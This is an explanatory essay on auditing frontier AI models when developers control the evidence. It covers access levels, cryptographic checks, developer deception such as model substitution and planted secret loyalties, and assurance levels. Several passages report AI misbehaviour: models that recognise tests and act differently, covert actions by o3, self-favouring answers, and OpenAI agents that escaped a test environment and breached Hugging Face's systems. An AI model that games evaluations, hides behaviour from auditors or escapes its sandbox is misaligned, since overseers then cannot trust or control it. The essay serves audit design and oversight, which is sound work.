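# Auditing frontier AI models when the developer controls the evidence

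## What an audit inspects and who produces it

In an AI audit, an outsider examines an AI model, or the company that built it, to check whether the company's claims are true. The most important claims concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. For example, a company might claim that its model will refuse to help with a cyberattack, or that the company isn't using a more dangerous version internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes such an audit as third-party verification that rests on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

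The developer grants that access and also produces most of what the auditor sees through it. Its staff train and store the model, run the servers that process the auditor's queries, and write the logs and reports. An accountant who doubts a company's cash balance can check with the bank, but an AI auditor rarely has a comparable outside source. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information that an auditor might use, from model weights to casual conversations with employees. Only a handful originate outside the company, and the auditor still gets some of those, such as user complaints and letters from outside researchers, from the company's own files.

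More access does not by itself make an audit's evidence trustworthy. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) separates how much an auditor sees from whether anyone could have fabricated it. An auditor with a full view of a model's internals may still be inspecting an artifact (anything the developer supplies for inspection) that the developer could have made up.

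### How a language model turns text into an answer

Most frontier models are language models, and understanding their technical artifacts requires a rough picture of how they run. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes some information from earlier tokens into every token's list, a step called attention, then multiplies the result by large tables of stored numbers and applies a simple non-linear function. Training sets these stored numbers, called weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. The numbers the model computes along the way, called activations, change with every input.

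After the last layer, each token $i$ in the vocabulary has a score $z_i$. Software converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ controls how often less likely tokens come up. It draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next. In a commercial product, the answer on the screen also depends on hidden instructions placed before the user's text, filters on inputs and outputs, and often a router that picks among several models.

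Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is computing from its weights and activations. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes one key technique, mechanistic interpretability, as reverse-engineering a model to learn how and why it behaves as it does. A network with hundreds of billions of weights or more is too large to read line by line, so researchers use other tools. The simplest is a probe. A researcher runs the model on a thousand honest statements and a thousand lies, for example, saves the activations $h$ at one layer, and trains a small classifier, typically $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier still works on fresh examples, the activations carry information about honesty, and an auditor can hope to catch a lie that isn't apparent from the text. But a probe may detect something that merely accompanied lying in the training examples. Researchers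 therefore also change activations by hand and check whether the answer changes, which is better evidence about causes. Other methods split activations into components that each seem to track one concept.

### The artifacts, and how each could mislead

A copy of the weights is about the most an auditor can ask for. With the weights and the code that runs them, the auditor can question the model in private, record every activation, and even train the model further to see how easily its refusals can be removed. But the developer produces and stores the weights, and nothing in them shows that they are the ones serving customers. The inspected model may therefore differ from the deployed model, the one that users or the company's own staff work with. A dishonest developer could hand over a tamer model, lightly retrain the real one before the handover, or fail to mention other versions. The same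 problem can arise innocently, in a form Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". Companies keep intermediate checkpoints, customer-specific versions and internal tools with wider permissions, so a true finding about the flagship product misleads anyone who takes it for a finding about the company.

How much an auditor can trust activations depends on who ran the model. If the auditor has the weights, they can compute the activations on a machine they choose, and the remaining doubt is whether they have the right weights. If the developer runs the model and delivers the activations as files, the numbers could come from another model or another input, or someone could have edited them without leaving visible signs. The developer could also leave out the layers that matter.

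An auditor who queries a model through a chat window or a programming interface (API) sees how the whole product behaves, including its filters. But the developer sees each question before the auditor sees the answer, and often knows from the account who is asking. It could send those questions to a more cautious model or change a few replies, which can be enough to alter the verdict. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changes are needed in a fairness audit of a yes/no classifier. The auditor compares the rate of favourable decisions in two groups and fails the provider if the gap $d$ exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. One changed decision moves the gap by at most $1/n_{\min}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group, so a failing provider must change at least $(|d| - \varepsilon)\,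 n_{\min}$ decisions to pass. With 400 queries split evenly and a gap one percentage point above the tolerance, that is two decisions. Chat models are a different setting, but similar arithmetic applies whenever the verdict depends on a rate. On 400 harmful requests, turning four answers into refusals raises the refusal rate by one percentage point.

Evaluation results are scores from tests that the developer ran itself, under conditions it chose, ideally with the prompts, scoring rules and transcripts attached. The developer can make them flattering without forging anything by running many variants or many attempts and reporting the best. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely includes the precise test conditions or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They propose that auditors rerun a sample of the internal tests.

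Training data shows what a model had the chance to learn, including dangerous chemistry and planted trigger phrases. There is too much of it for anyone to read, so the auditor works from samples or summaries, and a developer that draws the sample can leave out problematic material. The auditor may also receive a different dataset from the one used to train the model. Cryptography alone does not solve this problem. In the audit protocols that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines, the provider still supplies the model parameters and its own data, and might include no clean data at all.

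A company can steer a model's decisions even when its data and code are genuine. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this. In "hard" manipulation, the company edits the parameters of a finished model. On four datasets about credit, income and re-arrest, such edits could reverse the decision for every person except one, targeting one person at a time, while keeping the overall error score within 1% of the reference model's. This works when a model has roughly as many adjustable parameters as there are scored data points, because some combination of parameter changes then alters one prediction and leaves the rest the same. Auditors cannot detect the edit through black-box queries, but they can detect it by running the training code, which produces the unedited model.

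In "soft" manipulation, the company trains many defensible models and keeps the one whose output suits it. The effects are smaller, but the manipulation is harder to detect. An auditor who reruns the disclosed code on the disclosed data gets exactly the disclosed model, and could detect the selection only if the company had registered its search plan beforehand. Chou and colleagues studied small models on tabular data and assumed that companies would mislead but not lie outright. Their numbers may not apply to language models, and a company willing to lie would have more room to manipulate.

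Logs record what happened and when, including user requests, training runs and which chips ran which jobs. They are an obvious place to look for undisclosed training runs. But the developer controls the software that writes them, so it can delete or alter entries or turn logging off, and missing entries can look like a period of low activity. Records can also be unreliable without anyone cheating, or at least without proof of it. Godinot and colleagues note that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarization, and that errors in data platforms shared with academics have undermined published work.

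Documents and interviews can show what no measurement can, such as who approved a release, what the company knew, and why it overruled a warning. The documents range from safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) to board minutes and signed statements by managers. A developer needs no technical skill to leave something out of this evidence, but it can still be very useful. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, a private version of its August 2026 report along with much other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

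Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. The company did not hide this evidence from METR, but everyone else has to take METR's word for what it saw.

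### Hashes, commitments, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Several cryptographic tools can show whether an artifact has changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. In a commitment, the developer publishes the hash of a model or dataset and later shows the auditor the file. The auditor recomputes the hash to check whether the file has changed since the hash was published. If outsiders might guess the content, the developer mixes in a secret random number before hashing.

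A commitment reveals changes made to a file after the date of publication, but not whether the file was accurate or complete on that date. A false file can still have a valid hash. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example of possibly incomplete data from a register of 3,413 public web addresses, where the operator had to exclude 82 because they might have been read only in part. In 74 of those cases, the data stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the instrument's limit. The hash of a cut-off page is correct, but it is evidence only about the beginning of the page.

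Attestation is meant to counter fabrication that happens before a record is made. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the chip's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which code and data it is using there, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor who checks the signature no longer has to trust the developer about what ran, but does have to trust that the manufacturer is honest and that the chip's security has not been broken.

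A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the developer could prove that a certain answer came from the weights behind a published hash while keeping the weights secret. That proof would not establish that customers get the same weights, which would need separate evidence.

### Deceptive developers and test-aware models

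Audits can also be unreliable when the developer is honest. A model may pick up signs that it is in a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because of the test, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs referred to the test too often for the results to be reliable.

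When a model changes its behaviour because it recognises a test, an honest developer can be misled just as the auditor is, and the two can work on the problem together. A deceptive developer already knows how the model behaves and is trying to hide it from the auditor. More realistic tests may help with a test-aware model, whereas a commitment or an attestation constrains the developer but does not affect how the model reacts to a test. The developer's control of the evidence would be a problem even if no model ever recognised a test. The two problems overlap when a developer deliberately trains a model to recognise audits, which is deception by the developer.

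### Three cases from outside safety auditing

Volkswagen put such a mechanism into its cars. Its engineers began work in 2006 on a diesel engine for the American market but could not meet new limits on nitrogen oxides while keeping the car attractive to buyers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognised the public, standard test cycles and reduced emission controls on the road. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the violations involved about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, with emissions up to 40 times the standard.

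The discrepancy came to light in March 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University published results from driving the cars on actual roads, a test the company had not prepared for. Regulators asked for an explanation, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice, employees responded for over 18 months with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to charges that included obstruction of justice, for destroying documents. The company had shaped the test results, then its explanations to regulators, and then the documents that survived. Its settlement with the regulator requires testing in use with portable equipment of the type that had exposed the cheating.

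Meta's Ad Library, a public database where anyone can search Facebook and Instagram ads by keyword, is a subtler case. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to judge how well Meta dealt with scams. Citing internal documents, Reuters reported on December 31, 2025 (in a story also carried by Carrier Management, 2025) that Meta staff then identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days of that week. The stated aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta later built keyword lists for other countries.

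Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this, because the ads disappeared from the platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point, and it makes the case more useful to an auditor than a forgery would be. The search results were genuine, but they were no longer a fair sample because Meta could predict the searches. A clean result for popular keywords was weak evidence about scam ads that nobody searched for. Godinot and colleagues cite the episode as a reason to hide an auditor's queries from the company.

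The case closest to AI evaluation involves LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 alongside the model Maverick, but the score belonged to a different version. LMArena said, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers in them as consistently longer and more heavily formatted.

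It is arguable whether that amounts to cheating. Meta's announcement, which Willison also quoted, credited the score to an "experimental chat version", and the entry's name contained the word "Experimental". Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that no rule specifically forbade customised versions. It seems fairer to describe what Meta did as selection with minimal disclosure. The label also didn't disclose the extent of the selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the leaderboard in the month before the release. If 27 equally good variants differed only by independent, normally distributed noise in their scores, the best score would average about two standard deviations above the true value.

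None of the three cases involved a safety audit of a frontier model, and they don't prove that AI developers cheat in such audits. With Llama 4, outsiders could check the claim because Meta had published the weights of the ordinary version. LMArena added that version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to a social media post in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. If Meta had not published the weights, LMArena would have needed Meta's help to run that comparison.

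## Choosing the claim and the amount of deception to guard against

An auditor cannot test the claim that a model is safe until someone specifies what result would disprove it. The auditor also has to decide how far the developer might go to keep that result from appearing. It makes sense to decide both before asking for access, because evidence that would settle the claim if the developer is honest may be useless if the developer is deceptive.

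Safety cases offer a method for choosing the claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) starts from one top-level claim and breaks it into subclaims until each rests on evidence. It also covers "defeaters", hypothetical facts that would undermine the evidence if true. The kind of argument matters too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a developer may argue that its model is unable to cause some harm, that outside controls prevent the harm, or that the model is trustworthy.

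### Turning an assurance into a testable claim

A developer might claim that its deployed chat model has no hidden tendency to favour the developer's interests (the "neutrality claim"). Any competent chat model can write a flattering account of a company, so the developer can't argue that the model is incapable of favouring it. The claim has to be about what the model does, and "favour", "deployed" and "hidden" are too vague to test as written.

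Measuring whether a model favours its developer requires a baseline. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* used benchmark scores, and found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked their own companies' products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared answers to a forecasting question with different companies attached to it. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a roughly 3.2% higher probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035 when the company was Anthropic, its developer. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a roughly 3.9% lower probability when the company was Google. Because a model could pass on one measure and fail on another, the claim has to name the measure.

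The most thorough test comes from Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates. Other language models then scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the answers, which kept them from choosing whichever analysis gave the most striking result. Their statistical model was

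$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \nu_t + \theta_c\,\chi + \epsilon$$

where $Y$ is the score, $\mu$ is the overall average, and the next four terms adjust for the answering model, the story, the judge and the prompt. The last term, $\epsilon$, is random error. The variable $\chi$ is $+1/2$ when the story is about the company that made the model and $-1/2$ otherwise, so $\theta_c$ measures how much better company $c$'s models treat their own company than others. A value of 1 would mean wholly favourable answers about their own company and wholly unfavourable ones about the rest. The estimates were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no significant effect.

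A researcher looking for bias can test the hypothesis that $\theta_c = 0$, but an auditor needs more than this, because a small, noisy test would fail to reject it for almost any company. An auditor should have a margin agreed in advance, say 0.03. The claim then fails if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 0.03, passes if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. On Finke and Casper's figures, xAI, DeepSeek and (barely, with an interval of 0.031 to 0.064) Anthropic would fail. Alibaba, Meta and Google would pass, and OpenAI, at 0.023 to 0.048, would be undecided. These intervals pool three models per company, so they don't show whether any single deployed model would pass.

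"Deployed" has to cover the configuration as well as the weights. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when one model was told it was another, its self-preference followed the assigned identity. A company's hidden instructions often tell the model who it is, so a test without them could give a different result. More generally, changing the instructions, filters or routing can make an audit result obsolete even if the weights stay the same, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift".

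"Hidden" could refer to a secret plan or to an undisclosed tendency. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reserves "secret loyalty" for a model that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it, which excludes accidents. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and xAI called this unintended. For the neutrality claim, it seems wiser to test for the tendency, whatever its cause, because an auditor can measure it from the model's answers but needs access to documents and people to establish intent.

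A testable version might therefore be that during March, the model and configuration serving ordinary users had a $\theta$ below 0.03 on stories that the auditor chose, and that no input causes the model to favour the developer covertly. The first part is a statistical claim about a sample, while the second covers every possible input, so one counterexample would refute it but no number of ordinary answers could prove it.

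The next step is to look for defeaters. Finke and Casper checked whether the judges were partial and whether differences in the models' knowledge cutoffs explained the result, and found that neither was the case. They could not rule out that the models recognised the test. In at least 23 answers, all about news from after their training data ended, two Claude models mentioned that they might be being tested.

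### Four grades of developer conduct

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the developer shaped what the auditor tested. How much of the evidence the auditor can trust depends on whether the developer is honest, selective in what it shows, willing to substitute models or answers, or willing to plant hidden behaviour during training. Each level of deception includes the milder ones.

An honest developer supplies what it believes to be accurate and complete, so the auditor can use every artifact while allowing for mistakes. The developer's denial is still weak evidence, because the developer may not know about the tendency. Finke and Casper suggest that a company could create such a tendency by accident, for example by training on employees' internal writing, or that a model could develop one without anyone's help. An honest developer could also overlook how its model treats auditors. Krywko's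 *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that they were talking to AI lab employees.

A selective developer supplies genuine artifacts but leaves out the unflattering ones, so the artifacts it supplies are poor evidence about the rest. To support the neutrality claim, for example, the developer could offer only its newest model. At all four companies where Finke and Casper found partiality, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. The auditor should therefore sample from a full list of models and needs a way to check independently that the list is complete. Missing material is a familiar problem in audits of online platforms. Godinot and colleagues cite cases in which companies repeatedly delayed promised data, failed to provide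 it, or supplied data that didn't match what users saw.

If a developer is willing to swap the model or alter its answers, the auditor can no longer rely on answers from an interface that identifies the auditor, on activations delivered as files, or on logs alone. Weights are still evidence about the model they belong to, but not about what customers get. Answers collected unannounced through ordinary accounts are still largely useful. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that sometimes reported a model's response to a different input. Across 1,500 small classifiers, access to the inner layers, especially the early ones, helped most in detecting this. A real developer might falsify the activations from those layers too, unless the auditor computes them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests in sealed hardware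 and giving users a signed confirmation that they are talking to the audited model.

When a developer plants hidden behaviour during training, an auditor can test the genuine weights of the deployed model and still miss it, because the behaviour may appear only on inputs the auditor never tries. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that interface-only audits missed a planted loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it served, and often missed it even when they did, whereas checks of the training data detected it. The neutrality claim gives the auditor a small advantage here, because it names the suspected beneficiary. Training records become the most valuable artifact, provided the auditor can link them to the finished model. Some doubt will remain, because certain backdoors are provably undetectable.

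A single grade may not fit everyone in a company. An executive or engineer could plant a secret loyalty in a model without the knowledge of the staff who deal with the auditor, and the auditor could then be misled even if those staff are honest.

### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit's conclusion still depends on trusting the company. Higher levels require more access, time and money, and rely less on the company's good faith.

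AAL-1 is a study of one system that lasts a few weeks or months and is estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor gets API access to several versions, can turn safety filters on and off, and sees a limited set of internal documents. This access can reveal dangerous capabilities and obvious gaps between policy and documentation. But the auditor mostly trusts the company's statements and is unlikely to detect intentional concealment.

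AAL-2 takes months and might cost $1 million or more. It adds grey-box access, samples of training data and logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews across departments. Auditors rerun some internal evaluations and use statistical signatures to check that the inspected model matches the deployed one. They can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

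At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years, with white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and the authority to examine any decision. This is meant to catch most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs. The conclusion depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

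AAL-4 is for that sceptic. Several independent teams would use attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, and would take chips apart to look for tampering. The audit should hold up against a well-funded developer trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues expect it to expose small hidden training runs, secret systems without safeguards, and selective disclosure. They don't list backdoors planted during a disclosed training run, so AAL-4 may not be enough against a developer willing to plant one.

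They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI now, and want audits of the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. In September 2026, Krywko wrote that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

Three problems make the upper levels hard to reach. The hardest is completeness, because the auditor must be confident that nothing important is missing, and an employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The second is secrecy, because the information that would reassure an auditor is often what the company most needs to protect. As of January 2026, pilots of testing that keeps each side's information confidential from the other had used only small, non-production models. The third is that a company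 can change a system almost instantly, so auditors need monitoring that detects when an earlier conclusion no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues want funding and pilots for several partial remedies, including accounting for all computing power, proofs of how a company trained a model, and one-way data links that send out information about a data centre without letting commands in.

### Whether to assume good faith

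An audit is much cheaper if the auditor assumes good faith. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, and qualified people are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, says an audit team needs to match the development team role for role. But an auditor can guard against some deception without paying for all of AAL-4. Asking questions through ordinary customer accounts and requiring a published hash both cost little.

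It is also faster, which matters when a model may change within weeks. But speed helps little if the scope leaves out the important questions. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

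An auditor who treats a developer with suspicion may also lose its cooperation, and much of today's access is voluntary. That includes access to staff, which Chiodo considers more important than documents, and the employee-like access that GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends for embedded evaluators. Brundage and colleagues respond with the example of penetration testers, who attack a client's computer systems and still work with the client to fix what they find. If every developer faces the same checks, none has reason to feel singled out.

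Severe penalties for lying in signed statements deter only companies that expect someone to discover the lie, which weakens the argument that companies rarely lie in them. Volkswagen's employees kept up false explanations for over 18 months. A developer that discloses evidence selectively may never need to state anything false. Reporting duties can also be narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Still, a precise claim makes legal penalties more useful because it is easier to prove false.

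The case against assuming good faith starts with incentives. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Such dependence is a reason to change who pays auditors rather than to presume fraud, but until that changes, readers have to judge audits done under the present system.

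Past audits of online platforms give another, limited reason for suspicion. The incidents that Godinot and colleagues list did not involve safety audits of frontier models, and some may have been mistakes. Still, an audit that can't distinguish a mistake from concealment is little help to a reader who needs to know which it was.

Assuming the worst when a company refuses access also has a drawback, because the ratings lose credibility. When the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because the company disclosed little, some Google DeepMind staff said this made the ratings less credible. But Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood, points out that if assessors instead give their best guess about whatever a company withholds, a company with unexpectedly bad practices gains by staying silent. Brundage and colleagues favour adverse inferences when a company refuses without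 adequate justification. An auditor could also publish a best estimate next to a list of what the company refused, so that readers can decide how much the refusals matter.

For the neutrality claim, it seems reasonable to guard at least against substitution, because a few altered answers can change a close result and basic checks take little effort. Whether to guard against planted behaviour as well depends on how the model will be used. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* regards a model that favours its developer on thousands of government workstations as a serious problem, and at that scale the extra work looks justified.

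| Developer's conduct | What the auditor can still rely on | Checks it calls for | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | All artifacts, allowing for error and outdated information | Rerun some of the developer's tests; test the configuration that users get; repeat after major changes | AAL-1 |
| Selective | Each artifact as evidence about itself | Choose samples from a full list of models; register the tests in advance; compare computing records with disclosed training runs; report refusals | AAL-2 for cherry-picked results, AAL-3 for hidden systems |
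| Willing to substitute models or answers | Results the auditor computes from the weights, as evidence about those weights; answers collected unannounced; hashes published before the audit | Compare the inspected and deployed models; ask questions with known answers (canary queries); rerun recorded inputs on a trusted copy (replay); use attested hardware | AAL-3 for most cases, AAL-4 for sophisticated ones |
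| Willing to plant hidden behaviour | Observed answers, for the inputs tried; training records that the auditor can tie to the model | Inspect training data; search for triggers; examine internals; protect whistleblowers; state the remaining doubt | AAL-4, with gaps |

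## Obtaining access

Once an auditor has chosen a claim and decided how much deception to guard against, they have to negotiate access with the developer. The developer can shape the result without falsifying anything, by deciding which models the auditor may query and for how long.

### The case against relying on questions alone

Until recently, most outside evaluators had black-box access, meaning they could only send inputs to a model and read its answers. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. Even a large set of test questions covers a tiny share of the possible inputs. An evaluator who sees only final answers may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A model's explanations of its own behaviour are also unreliable.

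With white-box access, an evaluator can search for inputs that cause failures by using gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Apollo Research, a lab that specialises in detecting deception by AI models, summarises research it took part in. It argues that looking inside a model helps explain the model's behaviour, which justifies more confidence in a claim that it is safe.

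Sampling is a weak way to detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a forbidden answer to some question with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts all miss it is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$, so the auditor needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If $p$ is one in 100,000, that means 300,000 attempts at a single question. An auditor who can read the probability of each token can instead calculate the probability of a chosen answer from one run, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This only works for wordings the auditor thinks to check.

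The argument for deeper access has become stronger as models have become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator can't make these edits through a standard black-box interface. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access that the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo stands to benefit from such a rule, but the experiment is still a good reason to adopt it.

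### Three access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3. These levels describe only what an evaluator receives, unlike the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues.

At AL1, the evaluator queries the model through an API before release. They can also query checkpoints from earlier in training and a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. They can switch off the safety filters and read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The developer supplies the hidden instructions, information about its safety measures, the topics it excluded from the training data, and some statements about its internal test results. METR (2026) had roughly this access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol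 in June. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through an API, along with raw chains of thought and answers to a questionnaire.

AL1 can expose problems that a company has overlooked, but it offers little protection against a company that is hiding something. The developer chooses which checkpoints to offer and can still substitute models or alter answers, including the chain of thought. Its statements about internal tests can contain very little detail. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI simply assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

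At AL2, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data, change how the software picks tokens, and see token probabilities and the filters' responses. The developer describes its evaluation methods in detail and discloses more about the tools and settings of the deployed system. But AL2 adds no information about training data, because Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had disclosed more than AL1 already includes.

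Fine-tuning makes it harder for a developer to pass off a suppressed ability as an absent one, and token probabilities allow finer comparisons between the inspected and deployed models. But the developer's servers run the fine-tuning and supply the probabilities, so a developer that used a substitute model throughout the audit could still escape notice. A loyalty planted in training could also go undetected, since the auditor can't examine the data that created it.

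At AL3, the evaluator also gets full access to activations and gradients, can fine-tune the model towards any objective, and can test the filters directly. The evaluator receives complete internal reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and more time. Selective reporting becomes riskier for the developer because the transcripts may contradict the summary. The evaluator can also search the model's internals for planted behaviour, although the search may fail.

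Even at AL3, the evaluator may not receive a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest providing white-box access through an API or on the company's premises, so that the weights stay on its servers. This protects the model from theft, but the developer still computes the activations. AL3 also does not show that customers get the same model the evaluator inspected. An auditor who distrusts the developer therefore has to negotiate control of the computer separately from depth of access.

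Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They think AL2 is clearly feasible for frontier companies today.

### What the law requires

The three levels come from an attempt to interpret the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which would make AL1 the minimum. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

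The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week in 2025. During a longer audit, the developer may keep changing the model, so the evaluators could end up with a thorough account of a version that nobody will use. The Code lets a signatory do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

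American state law requires less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing its risks. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Both laws penalise false statements, but neither gives an outside auditor a right to enter the company.

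### The Hugging Face investigation and the September pledges

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how little access a company may grant even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues reported that the three researchers had six days, were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model. Six days is less than a third of the time that the EU Code considers appropriate for an ordinary evaluation. Agreeing on the questions in advance kept the work manageable, but the company also learned which facts would matter, and a problem outside those questions could easily go unexamined. Without access to the model, the researchers could not test whether it would behave the same way again. These limits don't suggest that the findings were wrong, but the investigation can't support a general conclusion about OpenAI's safety.

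According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the breach arose much earlier in development, so evaluators could not have caught it with more access to the finished model. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on procedures as much as on the model. For example, an evaluator can only learn from inside the company whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

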